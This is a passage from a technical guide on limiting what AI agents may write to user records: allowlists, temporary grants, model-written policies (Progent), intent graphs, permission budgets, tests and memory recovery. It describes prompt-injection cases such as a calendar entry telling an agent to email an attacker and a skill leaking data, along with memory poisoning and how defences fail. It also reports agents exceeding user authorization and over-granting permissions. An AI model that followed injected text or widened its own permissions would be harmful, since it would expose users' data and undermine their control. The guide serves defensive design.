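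A second model can take over some of the checking. In the experiment with the testers, Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, but in an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded what the user authorized, it missed 17%. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request like "Update my address everywhere" could cause the same error, because the user hasn't specified whether "everywhere" includes their bank.

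The agent doing the task is a poor choice for deciding whether to grant more permissions. In *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), four models operating Android phones answered permission requests that appeared during their tasks. During a calendar task, they granted a request from the calendar app in 26 of 32 trials. When the researchers changed only the app's name, to a music player called PiMusic, the models never granted the request. Their decisions depended heavily on which app seemed to be making the request, and instructions to be more careful didn't work reliably across models. The researchers suggest separating permission decisions from doing the task.

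### Predicting the user's answer

If users answer similar questions consistently, software could learn their preferences and ask less often. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this with 205 people recruited in the United States. Each participant imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about which data it could share with which tools. For each piece of data, they could choose to share it always, share it never, or allow or refuse it once and be asked again.

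The researchers kept only the "always" and "never" answers, and only from participants who had given such answers in at least five scenarios. This left 7,563 decisions by 181 people. To predict a decision, they gave a language model the participant's earlier answers, personal details such as age group and attitude to privacy, and predictions based on the answers of people with similar preferences.

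The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. A program that answered "always share" every time would have been right for 69% of them. With no history for a participant, the system's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below that of the simple program. It rose to 77.7% with answers from one to four earlier scenarios.

Accuracy also varied by subject:

| Domain | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Work and productivity | 87.4% |
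| Health and fitness | 87.1% |
| Entertainment | 86.8% |
| Shopping | 84.3% |
| Finance | 81.5% |
| Smart home | 80.1% |

Accuracy varied more between types of data. The system was right every time about fitness goals but only 59.1% of the time about payment details. In most of its errors on payment details, it refused requests that the participant would have allowed, which is inconvenient but doesn't expose anything. But across all the data, it approved 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused.

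A developer could automate only the decisions that the system predicts with high confidence. Wu and colleagues reached 94.4% accuracy this way, but only for 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer about three quarters of them. Leaving out the "ask me next time" answers probably also made the task easier by removing many cases in which people were unsure.

The study covers access to data, not changes to it. Someone who always lets a taxi service read their home address hasn't shown that they would let an agent replace it. Changes to the riskier fields are also rare, so a user might take years to build a useful history. A system that learns from people's answers also learns their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time.

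### Granting permission for one task

With a temporary grant, the user approves a limited permission once, and the gateway removes it when the task ends or the time runs out. For the house move, the grant could look like this:

```
{
  agent:    "assistant",
  record:   "user-2087",
  key:      "home_address",
  value:    "9 Harbour Road",
  uses:     1,
  expires:  "2026-12-05T11:15"
}
```

The gateway stores the grant where the agent can't change it. Before refusing a write to an unlisted key, it checks whether an unexpired grant covers that write. It should check for the three forbidden fields first, so that no grant can allow a write to `login_email`, `standing_instructions` or `approval_mode`.

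This grant allows only one write with one value, so it has the same effect as a confirmation. Grants become more useful when a task involves several writes. The user could approve the new address for the record, the grocer, the pharmacy and the magazine together, and the agent could make all four changes without asking about each one. Because the grant specifies the address, an attacker who took control of the agent during the task still couldn't send the user's deliveries elsewhere.

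If the grant left the value open, the harm bound would be 25 until the grant expired. Two half-hour grants in ten years would leave the field writable for one hour out of about 87,600. The risk wouldn't fall in proportion, though, because the agent would spend that hour reading shop pages and emails about the move, any of which could contain an injection.

A time limit helps even less with `mail_forwarding`, where a brief change can do lasting harm. Parkinson and colleagues recommend either forbidding permissions whose misuse can't be undone or requiring approval for each use.

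### Rules written by a model for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that uses a language model to decide what a grant should contain. The model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary code then checks every call against the rules and blocks any they don't allow.

The first rules for the house move might be:

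```
allow update_record       when key = "home_address"
                          and value = "9 Harbour Road"
allow list_shop_accounts
```

The agent can't yet change the address at the shops, because the model didn't know which shops the user has accounts with. After the agent lists them, the model can propose another rule:

```
allow update_shop_address when shop in ["grocer", "pharmacy"]
                          and value = "9 Harbour Road"
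```

By this stage the model has read outside text, which could contain an injection. Progent therefore checks whether the new rules allow anything that the old ones didn't. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that rules P allow, the change from P to P′ is a narrowing when:

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow the agent's policy, but any other change needs approval. To check, it uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a tool call that the new policy P′ allows and the current policy P refuses. For example, swapping the pharmacy for a bookshop would need approval even though the number of shops stays the same, because P′ would allow calls involving the bookshop that P refuses.

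In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues tried several ways of handling them, using GPT-4o for both the agent and the rules:

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First rules only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every widening approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first rules and every widening | 0% |

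The first set of rules accounts for most of the improvement. The 1.0% result is encouraging because it applies to a user who approves everything. The zero result depends on a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted payments or add an attacker's address, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that few people are that careful.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues think even a person would struggle to identify these tools without knowing in advance which ones to trust. Handwritten rules based on that knowledge reduced the rate to zero. A developer who knows exactly which tools the product includes could write such rules, but a user who has just installed an unfamiliar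 tool could not.

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only actions the task requires, such as persuading the agent to choose one legitimate hotel over another. A vague request can also lead the model to write rules that are too broad. Shi and colleagues address part of this problem with fixed rules that apply to every task and take priority over the model's rules. The developer of the example record could use fixed rules to block the three forbidden fields, however broadly the model interpreted "everywhere".

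### Why the list has to come first

A model that writes the list after reading an attacker's text may put the attacker's action on it. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, gives an example from AgentDojo. A user asks who else is coming to a networking event and wants their email addresses and a summary. Before the agent opens the calendar, a model writes a plan that includes only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker. Sending email isn't in the plan, so the code blocks it.

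Shavit's model writes this plan once, using only the user's request, the instructions given to the agent and a catalogue of the available tools. The plan is an intent graph that lists the steps, the tools each step may use, any limits on the tools' arguments, and which steps must come before others. Unlike Progent, the system never updates the plan, so later text can't widen it. But the model has to foresee everything the task will need, and it left out a needed tool in at least 15% of ordinary tasks.

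Shavit tested the checks on recorded runs of an older version of GPT-4o, covering 76 tasks:

| Check | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks with at least one blocked call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.7% | None |
| Planned tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Planned tools and arguments, with free lookups | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| Tools, arguments and order of steps | 2.0% | 31.1% |

With "free lookups", the agent could read the user's own data without a check. This didn't make attacks succeed more often, because an attack normally does its damage when the agent changes or sends something. Fetching web pages still needed a check, since an agent can leak data through the address it requests. Enforcing the order of steps stopped a few more attacks but blocked far more ordinary work.

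Shavit also rescored the tool filter that comes with AgentDojo, a simpler defence in which a model reads the user's request and chooses which tools the agent will have. The filter reduced attack success to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% without a defence. The agent with the filter could look for another way to do the task with the tools it had, whereas Shavit's recordings couldn't show how an agent would respond to a blocked call.

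Shi and colleagues also tested the tool filter, but their results were less favourable. They found that it made the agent less useful and let through more attacks than Progent. Their agent used a later version of GPT-4o, and they left out two of the attacks, which may explain some of the difference. The 6.5% and 1.0% figures are therefore not a fair measure of how much better Progent is.

For the twelve-field record, a tool filter would still need the key allowlist behind it, because a single tool, `update_record`, can change every field.

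As with fixed rules, the benefit may be smaller with newer models. Shavit ran 20 attacks on an undefended agent using GPT-5.2, and the agent followed none of them. This test was small and used only one kind of attack.

### Making permission a cost in the agent's planning

In all these systems, the agent chooses an action and other software decides whether to allow it. Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that the agent also see how much permission each option requires, so that it can choose a plan that needs less. They cite a test of 11 agents in which six chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

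They call their approach elastic least privilege. The agent has a small set of permanent permissions and can borrow others, up to a limit set by its owner. It pays for borrowed permissions from a budget that refills over time. If the budget runs out, the software takes them all back. The price is:

```
cost per minute = s x sum of (power x repetition)
                  for every borrowed permission

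s = 1 / (1 - share of a forbidden combination already present)
```

In their illustration, power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Repetition starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change something or communicate externally. A session with one of these has an `s` of 1.5, and a session with two has an `s` of 3. The software refuses any request that would add the third, even if the budget would allow it.

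In one example, a coding agent has to repair a project. It is charged 1.5 units a minute to borrow permission to read the code, and 12 to borrow permission to read and write. If it borrows read and write permission for 20 minutes, the charge is 240 units. If it reads for six minutes, borrows write permission only once it has found the fault, and returns everything six minutes later, the charge is 93.

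In a second example, the agent receives an injected instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gets temporary access to one private project after another, but each grant uses more of its budget than the last, so it has to stop after eight. The fixed rule prevents it from publishing anything, because that would complete the forbidden combination. The budget only limits how much private code the agent can read and for how long.

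Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that showing prices to the agent adds no guarantee, since a compromised agent can ignore them. Nobody has yet tested whether an ordinary agent would choose plans that use less of its budget, or whether it would save budget by leaving tasks unfinished. An attacker could also use up the budget so that legitimate work has to stop.

Every write counts the same, whether it changes `language` or `login_email`, so the example record would need different weights for different keys. The developer could use the harm scores as those weights. In the house move, the forbidden combination would also stop the assistant from changing the address anywhere once it had read the letting agency's email and the user's private record, unless the user granted a special exception.

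### Controls in current personal assistants

Meta released its personal assistant, Muse, in September 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can suggest an action, but a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Users can set read and write access separately and limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta as saying Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but is "kept apart from Muse at the system level".

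These limits are a consumer version of the temporary grant. Meta's executives also told Axios that people who get too many approval requests can start to approve them by reflex. Muse therefore asks for approval of more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones the user has already authorized.

OpenAI has a personal agent called Dots, but its published approval settings for ChatGPT's connected apps predate it, so Dots may work differently. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists these choices:

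| Choice | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Deny | ChatGPT doesn't carry out the action |
| Allow once | ChatGPT carries out this action only |
| Allow low-risk actions | ChatGPT carries out this action and future low-risk ones through the same account |
| Always allow | ChatGPT carries out supported future actions without asking repeatedly |

Users can choose "Always allow" only for some personal accounts that they have deliberately connected, and not for actions that need an additional safety review. A saved approval can't override restrictions set by the user's workspace or the connected service.

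OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* says that agents built by businesses must get approval for every write action by default. Depending on the app, the builder can turn off the approval requests or choose a setting for particular write actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes confirmations for high-impact actions when ChatGPT operates websites itself, and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites.

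Most of these settings apply to an app, an account or a kind of action, which may be too broad to protect a single field. Suppose a shop's app offers one action called "update profile". A user who chose "always allow" during a house move might also be letting the assistant change the email address that receives the shop's password resets. The shop could prevent this by offering a separate action for each field, or by not letting any agent change that email address.

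## Keeping the list correct as the system changes

A developer chooses a key allowlist to suit the fields and software that exist at the time. Both keep changing, so the list can become wrong without anyone editing it.

### How a correct list goes wrong

Adding a field is the safest change, because the gateway rejects writes to it until someone adds its key to the allowlist. The danger comes later, when users complain and a developer rushes to add the key without estimating the harm that writes to it could cause.

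Renaming a field can leave the old name on the list. Suppose the developer renames `notes` to `assistant_notes` and adds the new name so the agent can still save notes, but forgets to remove the old one. A year later, a colleague creates a different field called `notes`, where support staff record how to verify the user's identity by phone. The agent can write to this field because the old name is still on the list.

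When a developer splits a field, its value rules may not carry over to the new keys. If `dietary_needs` becomes `allergies` and `food_preferences`, and the developer adds both to the allowlist, the agent may be able to delete a peanut allergy without asking, because the value rule that prevented this still applies only to `dietary_needs`.

A temporary grant can also outlast its purpose. If the grant for `home_address` had no expiry date, the agent could still change the address years after the house move.

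The hardest change to notice is a new use for an existing field, because the record and the list both stay the same.

### A time zone that starts to control payments

The agent may write `timezone` freely because the field has only ever affected appointments. Now suppose the company's payments team decides to release each scheduled payment at 9 a.m. local time on the due date, and its software starts reading `timezone` to calculate that time.

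This can go wrong without an attack. A user who lives in Lisbon flies to Tokyo in December and asks the agent to update the time zone. Tokyo is nine hours ahead, so the rent leaves the account at midnight Lisbon time instead of 9 a.m. If the user's salary arrives at 8 a.m., the payment may fail or overdraw the account. An attacker could cause the same problem, or choose a time zone far to the west to delay a payment past the bank's daily cut-off.

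The developer can add the release time to the reach calculation as an extra item. With an invented score of 20, the figures become:

```
                                 Before    After
timezone                            2         2
Time when payments go out           -        20
Bound for timezone alone            2        22
Bound for the standing list        15        35
```

The bound for the standing list has more than doubled, even though the list has the same five keys and every new time zone still passes its value rule. With about 100 useful changes in ten years, the harm per useful write to `timezone` rises from 0.02 to 0.22. That is higher than for any other field on the list (0.15 or less) but lower than for any field left off it (0.6 or more).

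A separate `payment_timezone` field, which the user sets once and the agent can't write, is better than making the agent ask before every change of time zone. Asking would add about ten questions a year. With the separate field, the bound returns to 15, and a trip to Tokyo no longer changes when the rent is paid.

### Ownership and review

To catch changes like this, the developer can keep an entry for each key in a single file:

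```
timezone:
  owner:        calendar team
  agent_write:  yes
  value_rule:   name from the time zone database
  read_by:      [assistant, calendar]
  last_review:  2026-12-01
```

The owner of a key decides whether the agent may write to it and re-estimates the harm a write could cause when the system changes. The payments team may not know that an agent can change `timezone`, but the owner does.

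The file should be under version control, which means software records every edit and who made it. Anyone who finds `mail_forwarding` on the list can then look up when it was added and ask the person who approved it.

An agent, whether the assistant or a coding agent, may draft a change to the allowlist file, but a person has to approve it. A coding agent that gets a refusal while testing a new feature might try to fix the error by adding a key to the list, so its account shouldn't have permission to approve changes to the file.

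The `read_by` line is meant to prompt a review whenever another system starts reading a field. Software should enforce it, because the payments team may never open the file. PostgreSQL can limit which columns an account may read, so each system can have an account that reads only the fields registered to it. The payments software would get an error the first time it tried to read `timezone`, and the team would have to ask the owner for access.

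Firestore can't restrict read access to individual fields in a document. According to Firebase, an app retrieves the whole document or nothing, so the developer would have to move fields with different readers into separate documents. With either database, a system could still get the time zone through the calendar software, so the owner should also check where each registered reader sends the value.

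For temporary grants, the gateway can reject any grant that has no expiry date, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it.

### Tests for the twelve-field record

The tests should send requests directly to the gateway, using the agent's own credential. If a test asked the agent to attempt a forbidden write, the result would depend partly on whether the model sends the request. An administrator's credential might bypass the rules.

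Each new value should be valid and different from the stored one, except in the nesting tests. If a test used a malformed email address, the gateway might refuse it because of a value rule, and the test would pass even if `login_email` were on the allowlist by mistake.

| Request | Required result | Fault it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change `home_address`, `trusted_contacts`, `mail_forwarding` and `saved_payees`, one at a time, without confirmation | Refuse each | A key on the list by mistake |
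| Repeat those four with the user's confirmation of the exact value | Save each | A broken confirmation step |
| Get confirmation for one address, then submit another | Refuse | A confirmation that covers any value |
| Change `login_email`, `standing_instructions` and `approval_mode`, one at a time | Refuse each | A key on the list by mistake |
| Repeat those three with a temporary grant for the key | Refuse each | A grant that overrides the forbidden keys |
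| Delete each of the seven fields, then all seven together | Refuse each request | A check that looks only at the keys that remain |
| Send a new `login_email` inside an object called `settings` | Refuse | A check that ignores unknown or nested keys |
| Send an object containing `login_email` as the value of `timezone` | Refuse | A missing value rule |
| Change `timezone` and `home_address` together, without confirmation | Refuse both changes | A service that saves part of a request |
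| Change each of the five permitted fields | Save each | A gateway that refuses too much |

After every refusal, the test should read the record directly from the database and confirm that all twelve fields are unchanged. It should also check that the gateway logged the attempt and returned an error identifying the problem.

The test program should get the field names from the live database, so that it also tries any fields added since the last run. But it needs its own copy of the five permitted keys. If it read them from the allowlist, a colleague who added `login_email` by mistake would also change the expected result, and the test would pass. The developer should run the tests after every change to the record, the list or the gateway.

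All these tests would still have passed after the payments software began reading `timezone`, because the gateway was enforcing the list correctly. Only a review of the field's new use would have caught the problem.

### What logs reveal about unneeded and missing permissions

The owner can use the gateway's log to help correct the list. Permissions the agent never uses are candidates for removal, and repeated refusals may mean that the list is missing a key.

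Without such checks, unused permissions tend to accumulate. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* drew on more than 500 risk assessments of cloud accounts, which can belong to people or programs. The accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held, and over 60% had used none in the previous 90 days. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* covered 209 million accounts and found that they used 2% of their permissions overall, while those belonging to programs used 3%.

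These percentages are low partly because more than half of the accounts had access to everything. Microsoft counted over 40,000 possible permissions in the first report, so an account that held them all and used 400 would be using 1% of its permissions. The 2024 data came from customers of a Microsoft product for finding and removing unused permissions, and these customers may not be typical.

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 GitHub workflows, which are programs that automatically test and publish code. It reported that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Only 900 set their own permissions. The rest kept GitHub's default, which at the time allowed them to change the project's code.

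The 99.8% therefore mainly measures how many developers accepted the default. Koishybayev and colleagues counted all those workflows as over-privileged because they considered write access to code unnecessary for most such work. But they focused on projects where workflows were expected to make changes, so some workflows probably did need write access.

In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made read-only access the default for new organizations and new personal projects. Existing organizations kept their settings, and new projects inherit their organization's settings, so a project created after the change could still start with write access. That June, GitHub (2023) reported that many workflows still had write access they didn't need, and released a tool that monitors workflows and recommends the minimum permissions.

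*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) gives a newer estimate that 46.3% of 12,915 jobs were over-privileged. The current version of the paper bases this on data from October 2026. A job is a series of steps within a workflow that all share the same permissions. The researchers counted a job as over-privileged if any step held a permission that only another step needed, so their figure isn't comparable with the 99.8%.

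They also ran 39 of the jobs they had estimated to be over-privileged, and in 38 of them at least one step didn't use all the job's permissions. The number fell to 14 when they ignored permission to read information that was already public, so much of the excess was harmless.

A log can also make an unneeded permission look necessary. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, and found that 6,590 of them (9.6%) took actions that the user's task didn't call for. One skill was meant to show a graph of the user's work sessions, but it also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account. A log would show the agent using its permission to send messages, even though the user's task didn't require it.

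A user may need a permission that the agent rarely uses. In the invented record, the user changes `language` about once a year. If the changes come at random, there is a 78% chance that a 90-day period contains none. A rule that removed permissions after 90 days without use would soon stop most users from changing their language through the agent. The owner should count uses across all users and start with permissions with low use and a high harm score. Removing `language` would lower the harm bound by only 1.

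Moazen and colleagues found a similar problem with a GitHub tool that needs permission to open a pull request (a proposed code change) only when a job has modified files. If no files change during the monitored run, that need doesn't appear in the log. They therefore treat permissions inferred from logs as a proposal for the developer to review. If the inferred policy omits a permission that a step needs, their system refuses and logs the request, and the developer can add the permission.

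A refused write doesn't always mean that the list is missing a key. Twenty refused writes to `home_address` might come from people moving house or from a web page that tells agents to change the address, so the owner has to check what the users in those sessions asked for. Repeated refusals for `login_email` are a reason to investigate, not to add the key. If software added keys automatically after enough refusals, an attacker could get a key onto the list by repeatedly trying to write to it.

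In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues let the agent's owner decide which permissions it holds permanently. Software suggests adding a permission if the agent has borrowed it in a large enough share of recent tasks, and removing one that has gone unused. They note that frequent use shows the agent needs a permission, not that it is safe to hold permanently. They also warn that additions that are reasonable separately can add up to too much, so the owner should recalculate the bound for the whole list each time.

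### Recovering from a bad write

Suppose the user pastes an email about a conference into the chat, and text in the email leads the agent to set the time zone to Pago Pago in American Samoa. The gateway's log shows that `timezone` changed, but it doesn't contain the old value. To restore that value, the developer needs a history for each field:

```
{
  key:       "timezone",
  old:       "Europe/Lisbon",
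  new:       "Pacific/Pago_Pago",
  agent:     "assistant",
  session:   "s-48213",
  source:    "user's message",
  approved:  "not required",
  time:      "2026-12-05T08:14"
}
```

Code outside the model should write the history, and the agent must not be able to edit it. Anthropic keeps a similar history for the memories of its managed agents. Its log shows which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version or remove sensitive content from the history. Developers need to be able to remove content from a user record's history too, because it would otherwise keep every old address.

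The developer should restore only the affected field, since the user may have changed others in the meantime. The developer can use the session number to find everything else the agent wrote in that session, which is also suspect.

Restoring the time zone doesn't undo what other software did with the wrong one. The `read_by` line lists the systems to check for actions taken between the bad write and the correction. The calendar can recalculate its appointments. But if the payments software was still reading `timezone`, the rent went out 11 hours late, and someone may have to ask the landlord to waive a fee.

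A false note becomes harder to trace if the agent copies its claim into other notes, and deleting the original doesn't remove those copies. *MemoryDojo* (2026) measures how long the original false entry stays in memory (persistence) separately from its spread into new or rewritten entries (propagation).

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces these copies using records of what each claim, plan, action and memory was based on. Given an entry already known to be false, the software finds everything that depended on it. It keeps any claim or plan that an unaffected source also supports, withdraws memories that still repeat the false information, and reruns the steps needed to correct the answer.

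This method produced a correct answer in 128 of 150 test cases (85.3%), compared with 116 (77.3%) when a language model judged what to repair. But the error came back more often when the agent used the repaired memory again (26.6% compared with 12.1%). One possible reason is that the check for other support is lenient and can keep a plan for a destination and a budget when the unaffected source supports only the destination.

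The method also depends on complete records. If the software didn't record that a note influenced a booking, it can't find the booking. The software also can't reverse effects outside the system, such as money already sent.

If those records are missing, the developer can still delete notes by source. *memorywire* (2026) tested seven recovery procedures on a memory containing 30 false entries and scored each from 0 to 1 on how many false entries it removed, how much useful memory it kept, and whether the false information returned. Doing nothing and erasing everything both scored 0. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while searching for suspicious content scored 0.036. Deletion by source did not remove false information entangled with genuine entries, which a person would probably have to edit by hand.

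Deleting every note from a website would also remove correct opening hours and hotel details. *MemSecBench* (2026) found that preserving good entries was the main difficulty in selective repair.

When much of the memory is false, it may be better to restore an earlier version of the whole collection. *MemAudit* (2026) tested a method for finding bad entries after an attack. In one set of tests, the method reduced the attack success rate to zero when up to 15% of entries were poisoned, but it failed at 24% and above. For a user who saves about three notes a week, going back six weeks would remove about 18 notes. The developer can keep the removed notes outside the agent's memory and let the user choose which to restore.
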